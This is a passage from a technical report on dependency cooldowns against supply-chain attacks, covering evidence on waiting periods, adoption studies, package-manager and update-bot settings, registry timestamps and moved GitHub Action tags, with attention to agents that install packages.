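| Collection | Stopped by one day | Stopped by three days | Stopped by seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 attacks above | 5 (3 unclear) | 5 (3 unclear) | 5 (3 unclear) |
| 41 releases in *A Difference Without a Distinction* | 36 | 40 | 40 |
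| 21 incidents reviewed by Akash | 7 | 8 to 10 | 11 |
| 10 attacks reviewed by Woodruff | Not given | Not given | 8 |

Most of the benefit of waiting comes from the first day. Waiting three days catches a few attacks that take longer to find, and the only evidence that seven days catch more is torchtriton and perhaps one or two other cases. The stronger argument for seven days is that they leave a margin in case the next attack takes longer to find than past ones did.

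The value of that margin depends on a project's other checks. The package manager Homebrew waits only one day before it adopts new npm and PyPI releases. Schneider thinks one day is enough for Homebrew because a person reviews every version change, but recommends seven days for automated builds, which have no such review. An agent that installs packages unattended also lacks that review, so seven days suits it better than one. The longer wait delays ordinary bug fixes by up to a week, and urgent security fixes need an exception.

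### What projects have chosen

Waiting periods were first used to avoid broken builds. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Renovate, another update bot, which introduced a waiting period in 2019. npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours of its release, and a project that had already adopted the new version could fail to build once it was withdrawn. Security became the main reason for waiting only with the cooldowns of 2025 and 2026.

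Dependabot has offered a configurable cooldown since July 2025, and Tanaka and colleagues studied who turned it on. They started with the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories and kept the 1,462 that were active and had a valid Dependabot configuration. They then examined every change to the configuration files between July 1, 2025 and April 30, 2026.

In those ten months, 135 of the 1,462 repositories (9.2%) adopted a cooldown. None removed it entirely, but a few removed it from part of their configuration, mostly because Dependabot didn't yet support it there or had stopped opening pull requests. Nearly all of these later restored it. Adoption grew fastest in March and April 2026. The axios attack of March 31 may have contributed, but the researchers did not try to isolate its effect.

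The adopters tended to be larger and busier projects. The median adopter had 360 contributors, compared with 179 for the other repositories, and had received 54 pull requests from Dependabot, compared with 19. More than half of the adopters had a published security policy, compared with about a third of the others.

A repository can set a different delay for each ecosystem it uses, such as npm or pip. The researchers found 244 ecosystem settings with a general delay, ranging from two to 42 days, and 157 of them (64.3%) used seven days. Dependabot also allows separate delays for major, minor and patch releases, but each of these appeared in fewer than 10% of the configurations, and several projects that started with them later removed them. The researchers saw six increases in the general delay, all from three or four days to seven, and no decreases.

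To find out why projects adopted a cooldown, two of the researchers independently read the commit messages, pull requests and linked issues for all 135 cases. They identified a reason in 92, and security was at least part of the reason in 83 of those. In 43 cases, the project was responding to a warning from a linter (a program that checks files for known problems) such as Woodruff's zizmor.

The popularity of seven days is weak evidence that it is the right length. According to Nesbitt, zizmor warns by default about any Dependabot cooldown shorter than seven days, so some projects may have chosen that number just to avoid the warning. The person who recommended seven days also develops zizmor. Tanaka and colleagues say their data do not show that seven days is optimal and provide no evidence that cooldowns prevent attacks.

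GitHub introduced its three-day default in July 2026, after the study period. Since about 90% of the repositories in the study had never set a cooldown, the default probably reached far more projects than ten months of voluntary adoption had. But it delays only Dependabot's routine pull requests. An agent that runs `npm install` can still get a version that is minutes old unless the package manager also has a cooldown.

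### Relying on others to install first

Cal Paterson objects to cooldowns on moral grounds in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*. Paterson argues that they work only because people who didn't know to configure one install new releases first. Those people become unpaid testers, and when a release is malicious, everyone else learns about it because the testers were hacked. Paterson accepts that waiting can be sensible for an individual but rejects it as a standard for a whole ecosystem. Others worry that if everyone waited a week, malware would be discovered a week later.

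Woodruff replies that cooldown users depend on security companies rather than on victims. These companies scan new releases and have a financial reason to report malware quickly, because discoveries bring publicity. Brockmeier also quotes Woodruff's view that some people will always want the newest version and install it immediately.

Past attacks only partly support this reply. A security company reported the axios compromise, but users reported the ones in LiteLLM and Nx. Scanners might have caught those two soon afterwards, but there is no way to know how long they would have taken.

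The companies' motives are also in dispute. In the forum discussion under quad's *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, one participant pointed out that companies get press for finding malware in popular packages and doubted that they would serve everyone else as well in the long run. Another replied that greed is enough to keep companies scanning, without any need for goodwill, and that new companies would step in if the existing ones stopped. This argument is plausible for popular packages but less convincing for obscure ones, as the two years of function-flag suggest.

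If cooldowns become common, fewer users will come across malware in the first hours after its release, and detection will depend more on scanners and maintainers. Malicious packages could then stay up longer before removal. Nobody has measured this yet, but the possibility is another reason to wait longer than past attacks required.

One of Brockmeier's readers observed that the moral objection would apply equally to anyone who uses a stable software release while others find the bugs in the new one, and hardly anybody objects to that. Paterson's practical complaint is harder to dismiss. A cooldown is often set in a project's configuration file, so a single `pip install litellm` outside the project bypasses it. This can easily happen with agents, which often work in temporary folders and new containers.

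### Malware that outlasts the wait

An attacker who expects a seven-day cooldown can write malware that does nothing for eight days. A participant in the discussion of Woodruff's essay raised this tactic to criticize his estimate. The ten attacks in his estimate took place when few projects used cooldowns, so the attackers had little reason to plan for them. Once cooldowns are common, attackers may adapt, and the same wait could stop a smaller share of attacks.

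Woodruff accepts that "all defenses become weaker over time" but expects cooldowns to remain fairly effective. Attackers already want to stay undetected for as long as possible, but they struggle to do so while reaching many victims, because popular packages attract scrutiny quickly. Using an obscure package gives them more time but fewer victims.

Delaying the damage also increases the attacker's risk of detection, because scanners have more time to examine the code and maintainers have more time to notice a release they never made. The attackers behind event-stream and XZ Utils avoided the second risk because they had become maintainers themselves. An attacker with a stolen token usually has to hope that the real maintainer doesn't notice the release. A quicker way around some cooldowns is to present the malicious release as an urgent security fix.

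Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects more generally that waiting doesn't create trust. It argues that being 24 hours or even 30 days old doesn't make a package safe, and that a cooldown delays a maintainer's urgent fix just as long as an attacker's release. Sonatype prefers software that analyzes each new release and quarantines suspicious ones.

Sonatype sells a product that does this, but the point about age is correct. The company also accepts a short wait as one layer of protection. Waiting complements scanning because one company's scanner can miss malware that a competitor or a maintainer finds a few hours later. A project that waits benefits from all their findings, including those from scanners it doesn't pay for.

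### Upload queues and phased rollouts

Paterson wants to move the wait from the user to the registry. Every new release would stay in an upload queue for some days before the registry made it public. During that time, security companies could scan the release, the registry could show what had changed since the previous version, and volunteers could try it out. The registry would also notify the maintainers, who would then learn of any release they hadn't made. A stolen upload token would be much less useful because the attacker could no longer reach anyone immediately. Nobody would have to configure anything, so the queue would also cover an agent that installs a package outside a project.

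Woodruff agrees that a queue would be preferable, but thinks it is hard to take away instant publishing now that developers expect it. Brockmeier's readers added that urgent fixes would need a way past the queue, which attackers would also try to use. They also said that a developer with several libraries that depend on one another might have to wait for each in turn before using a new feature.

Paterson cites as a precedent the Linux distribution Debian, where a new package waits 2 to 10 days before entering the edition called testing. But Nesbitt explains that the package first goes to another edition, unstable, whose users receive it without that wait. Debian therefore also relies on some users going first, although its early users have chosen to do so.

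Neither PyPI nor npm, the two largest registries covered here, is known to hold every release for a fixed number of days. PyPI had announced no plans for an upload queue as of April 2026, according to Brockmeier. npm has moved closer to such a queue in two ways.

The first is scanning, which npm now does to each new package before anyone can install it, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). npm then publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for manual review. This typically takes about five minutes, which is enough for an automated scanner but not for outside researchers or a maintainer who is asleep. ChainDrop struck on August 4, a week after the announcement, so the scans failed to stop it if they already covered all new releases by then.

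GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes the second, an optional holding area where projects can upload releases. A release becomes installable only after a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. There is no minimum wait, but projects can restrict their automated build system to this holding area, so someone who hijacks the build can't publish a release without a maintainer's approval. This restriction might have stopped ChainDrop's first 11 packages, which the maintainer's own release process published.

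gem.coop, a community-run server for Ruby packages, has the nearest thing to Paterson's queue. Users who add `/cooldown` to the server's address don't see new releases until 48 hours after publication, regardless of their package manager's version. Nesbitt notes that the feature is still in beta. It is also optional, so other users still get new releases immediately.

Phased rollouts keep immediate publishing but spread the early installs at random. The blog Scott Takes proposes them because it considers cooldowns unfair to developers in Asia and Australia. The malicious axios version appeared at 00:21 UTC, after the working day had started in Tokyo and Sydney, so developers there were among the first to install it. Critics questioned whether this is a general pattern, and the blog's author admitted assuming that much activity happens around midnight UTC. The attack on keyv, by contrast,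 began at 09:35 UTC, during the European morning.

In a phased rollout, each project gets its own waiting time for each release. The package manager hashes together the project's identifier, the package's name and version, and the file's fingerprint. The result is effectively random but stays the same whenever the inputs are the same. The package manager converts it to a number *h* between 0 and 1 and waits 14 × √*h* days.

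This formula favors late adoption, although its author describes it as favoring early adoption. The share of projects that may install the release after *t* days is (*t*/14)², which is 0.5% after one day, 4.6% after three days and 25% after seven. Half of all projects would wait almost ten days or longer. Only about 80 projects in a million could have installed the axios malware during the three hours it was available. The average project would wait longer than under a seven-day cooldown, but an unlucky few would have almost no protection.

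Because so few projects would install a release early, finding malware would again depend mainly on scanners. Participants in the forum discussion of quad's post also expected cautious organizations to move themselves to the last phase, leaving even fewer in the first. If an agent starts a new project for every task, each project gets a new identifier and a new waiting time, so a company running thousands of such tasks will occasionally get a very short one. Although quad has published sample code, Nesbitt's survey of package managers and update bots doesn't list any that use phased rollouts.

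## Setting the waiting period in package managers and update bots

Most package managers can now enforce a waiting period without any change to the registry. According to the timeline in *package managers need to cool down*, pnpm and Yarn added a setting in September 2025, and Bun, Deno, uv, pip and npm had followed by February 2026. The tools use the same basic mechanism but differ in their units, their defaults and what they do when every suitable version is too new.

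### How the resolver applies the wait

The package manager fetches a list of a package's versions from the registry, which on npm includes each version's publication time. Its resolver subtracts the waiting period from the current time to get a cutoff. It drops every version published after the cutoff, then chooses among the rest as usual, normally taking the newest one that fits the version range. This relies on the registry's dates being correct.

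AWS documentation lists the publication times of several axios versions, which can illustrate how a waiting period works. If a package manager with a seven-day wait had resolved axios at noon UTC on May 27, 2024, for a project whose manifest allows `^1.6.5`, the publication cutoff would have been noon UTC on May 20.

| Version | Published (UTC) | Age at noon on May 27 | Old enough |
|---|---|---|---|
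| 1.6.5 | January 5, 19:52 | 142 days | Yes |
| 1.7.0 | May 19, 20:25 | 7 days 15 hours | Yes |
| 1.7.1 | May 20, 13:32 | 6 days 22 hours | No |
| 1.7.2 | May 21, 16:58 | 5 days 19 hours | No |

All four versions fit the range, but the resolver picks 1.7.0 rather than 1.7.2 because of the wait. If the same command had run two hours later, 1.7.1 would have been old enough and the resolver would have picked it.

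An agent that runs `npm install axios` without a version requests the release tagged "latest", which in this example is 1.7.2. npm's *Config* explains that if the tagged version was published after the cutoff date, npm uses the most recent earlier version that meets the cutoff. The agent would therefore get 1.7.0 without an error.

If the manifest had asked for `^1.7.1`, only 1.7.1 and 1.7.2 would fit that range, and both are too new. npm would stop with an error. pnpm's behavior depends on a second setting, `minimumReleaseAgeStrict`. According to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*, strict mode is on if the user has set a waiting period, and pnpm then refuses to install. If only pnpm's built-in one-day wait applies, strict mode is off, and pnpm installs a version that is too new. According to the release notes for pnpm 11.1.3, it then adds that version to the project's list of exemptions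 and prints a message.

pnpm's built-in one-day wait makes it prefer older releases when it chooses a version, but doesn't rule out newer ones. If an agent writes an exact version into the manifest an hour after its release, pnpm will install it. The built-in wait does stop an install when the lockfile already lists a version that is too new and not exempt. Setting `minimumReleaseAge: 1440` in the configuration keeps the wait at one day but makes it binding for newly chosen versions too. In strict mode, pnpm prompts a person at an interactive terminal to accept or reject the versions that are too new. Agents often run commands without an interactive terminal, in which case pnpm stops and lists all of those versions.

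Some refusals are harmless and resolve themselves. Large projects often publish several packages together, each requiring the exact matching version of the others. If two of them come out ten minutes apart and the waiting period is a week, there will be ten minutes when one is old enough to install and the other isn't. Renovate's `minimumReleaseAgeBuffer` setting covers this gap.

Early versions of these filters also had bugs. Kochan, in *pnpm 10.17*, lists two fixes made one minor release after pnpm introduced its wait. Before these fixes, pnpm skipped the check when a project specified an exact version and the package's version list came from the local cache. It could also replace a stable release that was too new with a prerelease, an unfinished version meant for testing. A team that relies on a wait should therefore keep its package manager up to date.

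### Which tools support it

The table shows support as of late 2026. "Expected" in the last column means that the tool applies the wait while choosing versions, so the wait should also cover transitive dependencies.

| Tool | Setting | Unit | Default | Covers transitive dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm 11.10 and later | `min-release-age` | Days | Off | Yes |
| pnpm 10.16 and later | `minimumReleaseAge` | Minutes | One day since pnpm 11; off before | Yes |
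| Yarn 4.10 and later | `npmMinimalAgeGate` | Minutes, or a duration such as `7d` | One day since 4.15 | Expected |
| Bun 1.3 and later | `minimumReleaseAge` | Seconds | Off | Expected |
| Deno 2.6 and later | `minimumDependencyAge` | Minutes or a duration | Off when introduced | Unclear |
| uv 0.9.17 and later | `exclude-newer` | Date, or a duration such as `7 days` | Off | Expected |
| pip 26.1 and later | `--uploaded-prior-to` | Date or duration | Off | Expected |
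| Poetry 2.4 and later | `solver.min-release-age` | Unclear | Off | Expected |
| Bundler 4.0.13 and later | `cooldown` | Days | Off | Yes |
| Cargo (test builds only) | `min-publish-age` | Duration | Off | Expected |
| Go | None; proposal under discussion | – | – | – |
| Dependabot | `default-days`, under `cooldown` | Days | Three days | Not reliably |
| Renovate | `minimumReleaseAge` | Duration such as `3 days` | Off; three days for npm packages in its "best practices" preset | Not reliably |

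uv, pip and Poetry install Python packages, Bundler installs Ruby packages and Cargo installs Rust packages. Deno runs JavaScript and also manages its packages. Since version 2.8, Deno reads npm's `min-release-age` as well as its own setting.

Sources disagree about Yarn's default waiting period. The release notes for Yarn 4.15 give one day, as does JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY*, a support notice for customers of its private registry software. But the published schema of Yarn's settings gives three days. The release notes are tied to a specific version, so one day is the more likely value for 4.15. A project can avoid the uncertainty by setting its own value.

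JFrog issued its notice because customers who upgraded to pnpm 11 or a recent Yarn may suddenly find the newest packages blocked. The notice also explains how to turn off the waiting period. npm still has no waiting period by default.

### The dispute over transitive dependencies

Vishal Agarwal, chief technology officer of Averlo, told the software security company ReversingLabs that cooldowns cover only "what you explicitly install" and not everything an application depends on. By Agarwal's figures, the average application contains over 1,100 open-source components, 64% of them transitive dependencies. If the claim were right, a cooldown would miss most of what an agent installs.

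In both npm and pnpm, the waiting period covers transitive dependencies as well as direct ones. pnpm applies the wait to all dependencies, according to its documentation. npm applies it to the whole dependency tree, and if a user exempts one package, that package's own dependencies still have to wait. Many projects install axios only as a transitive dependency, so a wait limited to direct dependencies would not have kept the malicious version of axios out of those projects.

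The claim is closer to the truth for update bots. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes a failure involving caniuse-lite, a package of browser data that gets a new version almost every day. To propose an update to one of a project's direct dependencies, Dependabot regenerated the lockfile with pnpm, which pulled in a caniuse-lite version less than a day old. The project's automated build used pnpm 11, which refused to install that version.

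Dependabot had checked the age of the package it was updating, but not the ages of the other packages that changed in the lockfile. This project was protected because its package manager had its own waiting period. An npm project with no `min-release-age` could have installed the new version without anyone noticing. Setting the waiting period in the package manager is therefore more important than setting it in the update bot.

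### Fixed dates and rolling waits

Some tools also accept a fixed cutoff date. npm has a separate setting, `before`, while uv and pip accept either a date or a duration in the same setting. If `before` is May 20, 2024, npm will choose axios 1.7.0 for the range `^1.6.5` whenever it runs, provided the registry still offers that version. A fixed date is useful for repeating an old build or finding when a bug first appeared.

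A fixed cutoff date works poorly as a security measure. If someone sets it to today's date, it allows a release from yesterday. As the months pass, it blocks new malware but also every new bug fix. A rolling wait moves forward with the calendar, so it always excludes only the most recent releases. The same command can give different results on different days, but a lockfile prevents this. Most projects should use a rolling wait together with a lockfile.

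npm users should check for an old `before` date when they add a rolling wait. If both settings are in the same configuration file, `before` wins. A date that someone added last week to track down a bug can therefore replace a 14-day wait, and npm will give no error.

pip accepted only fixed dates until version 26.1 in April 2026. *package managers need to cool down* mentions a workaround by Seth Larson, who works on Python security: a scheduled job that regularly moved the date in pip's configuration file forward. If the job stopped running, the project would miss new releases but would not become more exposed to malicious ones.

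A smaller problem is that a version can become old enough to install during a long build. Fromager's *Protect Against Supply-Chain Attacks with Release-Age Cooldown* describes how the tool, which builds Python packages, fixes the cutoff when a run starts so that every package has the same one. pnpm has a similar option, `referenceTime`, which calculates the wait from a chosen moment instead of the current time. If the project's configuration sets it more than ten minutes into the future, pnpm stops with an error. Without that limit, a future date could cancel the wait.

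### Versions already in a lockfile

A waiting period applies when the resolver chooses a version. If a lockfile already lists a version, many tools install it regardless of its age. Bundler does this on purpose so that existing lockfiles keep working. If only some members of a team have configured a waiting period, a developer or agent without one can resolve a malicious version and commit the lockfile, and everyone else will then install it.

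pnpm closed this gap in version 11.1.3. Before it downloads any package, it now checks every lockfile entry against the current waiting period and stops if one is too new. A setting called `trustLockfile` turns the check off. pnpm advises against using it wherever outside contributors can edit the lockfile. The same caution makes sense for a repository where agents commit lockfiles that nobody reads closely.

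Projects with other package managers can add a separate check to their automated build. AWS's *package version age gating* describes one that looks up when each chosen version was first published and fails the build if any is newer than the cutoff. This catches new versions however they got into the lockfile. The check has to run before the install, because otherwise a malicious install script could do its damage first.

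### Installs outside the project

A waiting period set for the user account or the whole machine also covers installs in temporary folders, which a project's configuration file misses. npm reads separate configuration files for the project, the user and the machine, and pnpm has a global `config.yaml`.

This still leaves two weaknesses. First, project settings override user settings in npm, so if an agent downloads a repository whose `.npmrc` file sets `min-release-age=0`, the user's seven-day wait won't apply there. Second, a new container doesn't include the configuration files from the developer's laptop.

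A team can set npm's waiting period with an environment variable by putting `npm_config_min_release_age=7` into the container image that its agents use. npm treats any variable whose name starts with `npm_config_` as a setting and gives it priority over every configuration file, so a repository's `.npmrc` can't shorten or disable the waiting period. Bundler and pnpm also read settings from environment variables. An option typed on the command line still overrides the variable, so the variable protects against forgotten and careless settings but not against an agent that deliberately turns off the waiting period.

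Setting the wait only on the command line is less reliable because npm doesn't pass `min-release-age` to other programs it starts. A script that runs a second `npm install` would not inherit it.

### Tools without a wait

Go and the standard package managers for PHP, .NET and Dart have no waiting period, but all four projects have open proposals to add one. Cargo has a waiting period only in its nightly test builds. There seems to be no proposal for the Java build tools Maven and Gradle.

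An update bot can delay the updates it makes in some of these ecosystems, but an agent that runs `go get` can still receive a version published ten minutes earlier. Rust developers can use cargo-cooldown, an independent wrapper that adds a waiting period to stable Cargo. In the other ecosystems, a build check like the one AWS describes is an option if the registry provides publication dates.

Wrappers can also help people who can't upgrade an old package manager. SafeDep's PMG sits between npm and the registry and removes new versions from the list before npm receives it. If an older version fits the range, npm uses that one; otherwise, the install fails. The wait doesn't apply when npm already has a fixed download address, as it does with some lockfiles. PMG also wraps other package managers to run different checks, but its wait works only for npm.

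### Bots and package managers with different waits

A bot's delay doesn't apply to local installs, so the package manager needs its own waiting period. The bot's delay should be at least as long, or updates will fail. Akaike (2026), in *I set up dependabot to match npm's min-release-age*, found that Dependabot ignores a wait set only in `.npmrc`, so it kept opening pull requests for versions that npm refused to install. A project with a seven-day wait in npm and Dependabot's three-day default can expect the same problem. Akaike solved it by configuring both tools. Otherwise, repeated failures give people and agents a reason to shorten the package manager's wait.

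Renovate's documentation page *minimum release age* recommends adding `internalChecksFilter=strict`, which stops the bot from creating a branch or pull request until the version is old enough. Many projects build every new branch automatically, so a malicious update could run its code before anyone reviews or merges it. The page also warns that the wait works differently depending on the package manager and the package's source.

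### Settings that silently do nothing

The tools use more than a dozen names for this feature, and a wrong name or unit often produces no error. Tanaka and colleagues found a popular repository whose Dependabot configuration appeared to set a four-day cooldown but said `default: 4` instead of `default-days: 4`. During the period they studied, Dependabot ignored the unknown name and treated the missing `default-days` as zero, so they excluded the repository from their analysis.

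Package managers also measure the waiting period in different units, so a value copied from one to another sets the wrong wait. npm uses days, pnpm uses minutes and Bun uses seconds. A seven-day wait is therefore 7 in npm, 10080 in pnpm and 604800 in Bun.

Even a correct setting can fail if the tool is too old or reads it from a different file. According to pkgstats' *pkg quarantine*, npm versions before 11.10 silently ignore `min-release-age`. Recent versions of pnpm read only login, registry and network settings from `.npmrc`, so the waiting period has to be set in `pnpm-workspace.yaml` or the global configuration. Yarn had a bug that ignored the letter in values such as `7d`, which would presumably have turned seven days into seven minutes. The University of Cambridge's *use package managers securely* shows Yarn 4.14.1 correctly converting `3d` to 4,320 minutes. On older versions it is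 safer to write the number of minutes.

Published advice contains such mistakes too. Socket's *npm introduces minimumreleaseage and bulk oidc configuration* (2026) calls npm's setting `minimumReleaseAge`, which is the name pnpm and Bun use for theirs. An agent asked to configure a waiting period could easily make the same mistake, because the settings are all recent and have similar names.

### Checking the configuration

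Several programs look for these mistakes. One of them, pmsec (documented on pkgstats), reads each package manager's configuration and reports a failure if the waiting period is missing or shorter than a chosen number of days. It can also write the settings. If the installed package manager is too old to use the new setting, pmsec still saves it and prints a note below the success message, where an agent could overlook it.

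The same documentation suggests turning off the waiting period only for the command that downloads pmsec, in case the wait blocks it. That would exempt pmsec from the rule it checks. Installing a pmsec version older than the waiting period avoids the problem.

Arnica's *depsguard 0.1.33*, a similar scanner, checks that Yarn is at least version 4.10 before looking for its setting, so it doesn't approve a setting that the installed version can't use. For update bots, zizmor can warn about a missing or short Dependabot cooldown and fix it automatically. The security company StepSecurity offers a check that examines pull requests instead of settings and fails any that adds an npm package version younger than the limit.

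A scanner that reads one configuration file can miss an environment variable or project setting that overrides it. The most direct test is a simulated install. npm's `--dry-run` option reports the planned changes without making them. caniuse-lite is a good test package because its newest version is almost always less than a week old. If `npm install caniuse-lite --dry-run` lists a version less than seven days old, the seven-day wait isn't working. The test should run in the same container and folder as the agent, since the developer's laptop may have different settings.

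## Deciding which dates and metadata to trust

A correctly configured cooldown still fails if the tool counts from the wrong date. A release can come with several dates, a version number, a description and popularity figures, and its publisher can choose many of these. An agent comparing packages sees them all together, so it helps to sort them by who controls them.

A registry records the time when it receives a file, and the publisher can't change that time. Renovate accepts only dates that come from the registry. Its documentation explains why using the example of Docker container images. An image can carry a creation date in an annotation, but the publisher writes that annotation and could backdate a new image to skip the wait.

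The publisher also writes the README, the author field and the link to the source repository. They can also set commit dates, because Git takes these from the computer that makes the commit. They choose the version numbers too, which don't always follow the order of publication. The axios attackers, for example, published 0.30.4 after 1.14.1.

### Where registries keep the upload time

npm's full document for a package has a field called `time`, which gives the publication time of every version. Package managers normally request a shorter document, and Kochan, in *pnpm 11.23*, notes that npm's public registry leaves `time` out of it. A package manager with a cooldown therefore has to download the full document, which can run to several megabytes for a popular package.

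Some private registries include `time` in the short document, but the list can be incomplete. Before version 11.23, pnpm could respond to missing dates by discarding versions that were old enough to pass the waiting period and falling back to the lowest version in the allowed range. The waiting period could therefore have caused an agent to install an outdated release with known security holes. pnpm now fetches the full document when dates are missing.

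PyPI's index has included upload times since PEP 700, a 2022 standard. It gives a time for each file, not for the version as a whole. One version often has several files, such as builds for different operating systems, so a file added later to an old version has a newer date.

RubyGems is less convenient because its compact index, which Bundler uses to choose versions, contains no dates. Bundler's cooldown has to get them from a separate interface. An open proposal would add dates to the compact index and remove the need for the second request.

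Other registries vary more. For Maven packages, Renovate can use the server's `Last-Modified` header for a file. For container images, it can get dates from Docker Hub but not from GitHub's, Quay's or Amazon's registries. On JSR, a registry for JavaScript and TypeScript, packages with no explicit date default to a placeholder of September 18, 2025, so any version with that date now passes every normal cooldown.

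### When a private mirror omits the time

Many companies place a private mirror between their developers and the public registry. The package manager then gets its dates from the mirror, and some mirrors supply none.

By default, pnpm skips the age check for a package with no dates and installs it. Setting `minimumReleaseAgeIgnoreMissingTime: false` makes the install fail instead. Even with the default, pnpm stops if the registry's metadata for a package has a date for every version it lists but doesn't include the version in the lockfile. Because the registry supplies dates, the missing version probably never came from it.

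Before version 42, Renovate treated a release without a date as having passed the waiting period. It now holds such releases back, possibly forever. A project can solve this for public packages by listing the public registry ahead of the mirror in Renovate's settings, so that Renovate gets their dates from the registry. Internal packages need a different solution.

Schneider warns that pip's age limit silently does nothing behind some mirrors. A team can test its own mirror by running a pip download with the cutoff date set to 2000, before PyPI existed. If pip still finds a version, the limit isn't working.

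When a mirror doesn't supply a version's publication date, the package manager can't calculate the version's age, so refusing the install is the safer choice for agents. The error may be inconvenient, but without it a team might never notice that the mirror has been preventing the cooldown from working.

The clock on the installing machine matters too. A container whose clock runs a week fast cancels a seven-day wait.

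### The Dependabot case

GitHub Actions are reusable steps for automated workflows, which fetch them directly from Git repositories. A workflow usually refers to an action by a tag, a name such as `v5` that points to a particular commit. No package registry records an upload date for actions, so a tool has to choose between the commit date, the date someone pushed the tag and the GitHub release date. Go modules also come from Git tags and raise the same problem.

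Dependabot's cooldown for GitHub Actions counted from the commit date. If a maintainer had tagged a commit 100 days ago but published the release yesterday, the release would have passed a seven-day cooldown immediately, although hardly anyone had tried it. This can happen without bad intent, but the cooldown also relied on a date from the publisher's own computer, which Renovate's rule about registry dates tries to avoid.

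GitHub doesn't appear to have announced a fix. Dependabot 0.369.0 added a cooldown filter for GitHub Actions, with no mention of a different date. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) describes the wait as time since a release became available "on its registry", which doesn't fit actions. GitHub's *Dependabot options reference* counts from a version's release but doesn't define that date for actions. Until GitHub clarifies this, the safest assumption is that Dependabot still uses the commit date.

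Finding a better date isn't simple. Renovate also uses the commit date when it follows GitHub tags, because GitHub's API no longer provides the time of the push. Even a repository's owner may be unable to find out when a tag was moved. According to its *Security Incident Report*, Xygeni couldn't establish exactly when an attacker had moved the `v5` tag of its own GitHub action, because GitHub's activity logs don't show changes to tags the way they show changes to branches.

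### Old tags with new code

codfish/semantic-release-action is a GitHub Action that automates software releases. It has been in use since 2019, and thousands of workflows refer to it. On June 24, 2026, at 15:39 UTC, an attacker pushed malicious code to its repository and moved existing version tags to it. Prabhu (2026), in *codfish/semantic-release-action GitHub Action has been compromised*, mentions seven tags at one point, but the full list has 23. Fifteen of them, from `v2.2.1` to `v5.0.0`, ended up pointing to the same commit.

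A workflow that referenced `v3.0.0` and ran that evening received code from the same afternoon. The version name hadn't changed, and no one using the action received a notification. GitHub looks up the tag each time a workflow runs, and no resolver checks the tag's age.

Age checks in an update bot may not help either. According to Renovate's documentation, when someone moves an existing GitHub tag, Renovate may still count the waiting period from the original release date, so the changed code can pass immediately. The documentation makes an exception for updates that follow GitHub releases, which have their own publication dates, but moving a release's tag doesn't obviously change that date.

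Docker Hub handles this better because it records when someone last pushed a tag. If a publisher pushes new content under an old tag, Renovate's wait starts again. Unchanged content can also look newer than it is, but this only delays an update.

StepSecurity's Varun Sharma (2026) reported a very similar attack on another action, simonecorsi/mawesome, later on the same day as the codfish attack. Sharma also reported, in *actions-cool/issues-helper GitHub Action Compromised* (2026), that an attacker had moved every tag of that action to commits outside its normal history five weeks earlier.

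Commit dates helped expose the attack on issues-helper. According to blog.stephane-robert.info, the attacker made a separate commit for each of 53 tags, with messages that copied the maintainer's style. All the commits were dated within a little over three minutes, far too fast for a person writing them by hand. Commit dates can therefore raise suspicion, but ordinary-looking dates don't prove that a commit is legitimate, because whoever makes the commit can set them.

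A tag may move for routine reasons. Many maintainers move a tag such as `v5` to each new release in that series so that users get updates automatically. jvt.me's *A deep dive into the wild world of GitHub Actions' tagging formats* (2026) found that some also move minor-version tags such as `v3.5` with each new patch. A moved tag for a complete version number, such as `v3.5.0`, deserves much more attention.

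### What hashes and immutable versions add

A full commit identifier is a hash of the commit's contents and history, so changing any file changes the identifier. Prabhu notes that the codfish attack did not affect workflows that referred to a clean commit by its full identifier, because they kept fetching the same code wherever the tags pointed. The hash in a lockfile protects a package in the same way.

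A commit identifier, like a lockfile, may point to malicious content, and Schneider points out that an update bot can be what introduces it. The bot updates the identifier by looking up where the tag points now, so if it runs after an attack, it can replace a clean commit with the attacker's in a pull request that looks like a routine update.

Schneider recommends checking that a new commit belongs to the action's repository history by comparing it with the repository's tags and branches. The comparison with branches matters most. In the codfish attack, the attacker moved existing tags to the malicious commits, so the commits matched those tags, but the project's `v5` branch stayed clean. The commits in the issues-helper attack belonged to no branch.

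Renovate can pin an action by replacing its tag with the identifier of the commit the tag currently points to, but by default it waits until the newest matching release is old enough. If the action has frequent releases, the newest one may never be old enough, and the workflow keeps following the tag in the meantime. Renovate's documentation therefore suggests a shorter wait, or none, the first time an action is pinned. This is reasonable because the workflow already runs whatever the tag points to. A person or scanner should still check the commit first, since pinning it right after an attack would keep the malicious version in place.

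Release dates are more reliable when versions are immutable, because each version number is tied to fixed content. npm doesn't let publishers reuse a version number, even after they delete the release. If npm's records show that axios 1.7.0 came out on May 19, 2024, its code hasn't changed since then. The same isn't true of npm's "latest" label, which moves from release to release much as `v5` does on GitHub.

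GitHub's immutable releases lock a release's files and tag, but projects have to turn them on. According to Schneider, immutable releases protected some files in the Trivy attack, but the attackers still moved other tags. Xygeni discovered that branch protection rules don't cover tags.

Locking a tag helps only if it points to a clean commit. After moving the codfish tags, the attacker used GitHub's repository rules to make them immutable. The maintainer couldn't point them back to clean commits without first finding and disabling those rules. So anyone checking that a tag is locked also has to check when it was locked and what it pointed to before.

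### The age of a version and the age of a package

A cooldown measures the age of each version separately. With a one-hour wait in Renovate, a version published at 00:10 becomes eligible at 01:10, even if another version is published at 01:10. The newer version must wait its own hour. Daily releases therefore don't restart the wait for earlier versions.

The age of a package is the time since someone first published anything under its name. npm also gives the date of that first publication, as `created` in the same `time` field. A package can be much older than its latest version. keyv was years old when an attacker published 6.0.0, so a rule that checked only the package's age would have let the malicious version through.

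Package age is more useful for unfamiliar names. If an agent invents a package name and an attacker registers it, the package will be new at first, although the attacker can get past an age check, like a cooldown, by waiting longer. A team could require any package that its projects don't already use to be at least a few months old, since few projects urgently need a newer one. Package managers' cooldown settings count only the age of each version, so this rule needs a separate check.

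Neither age guarantees safety, as function-flag's two years on npm show. Package age also doesn't show who controls the package now, which was the problem with event-stream.

### What a signature's timestamp proves

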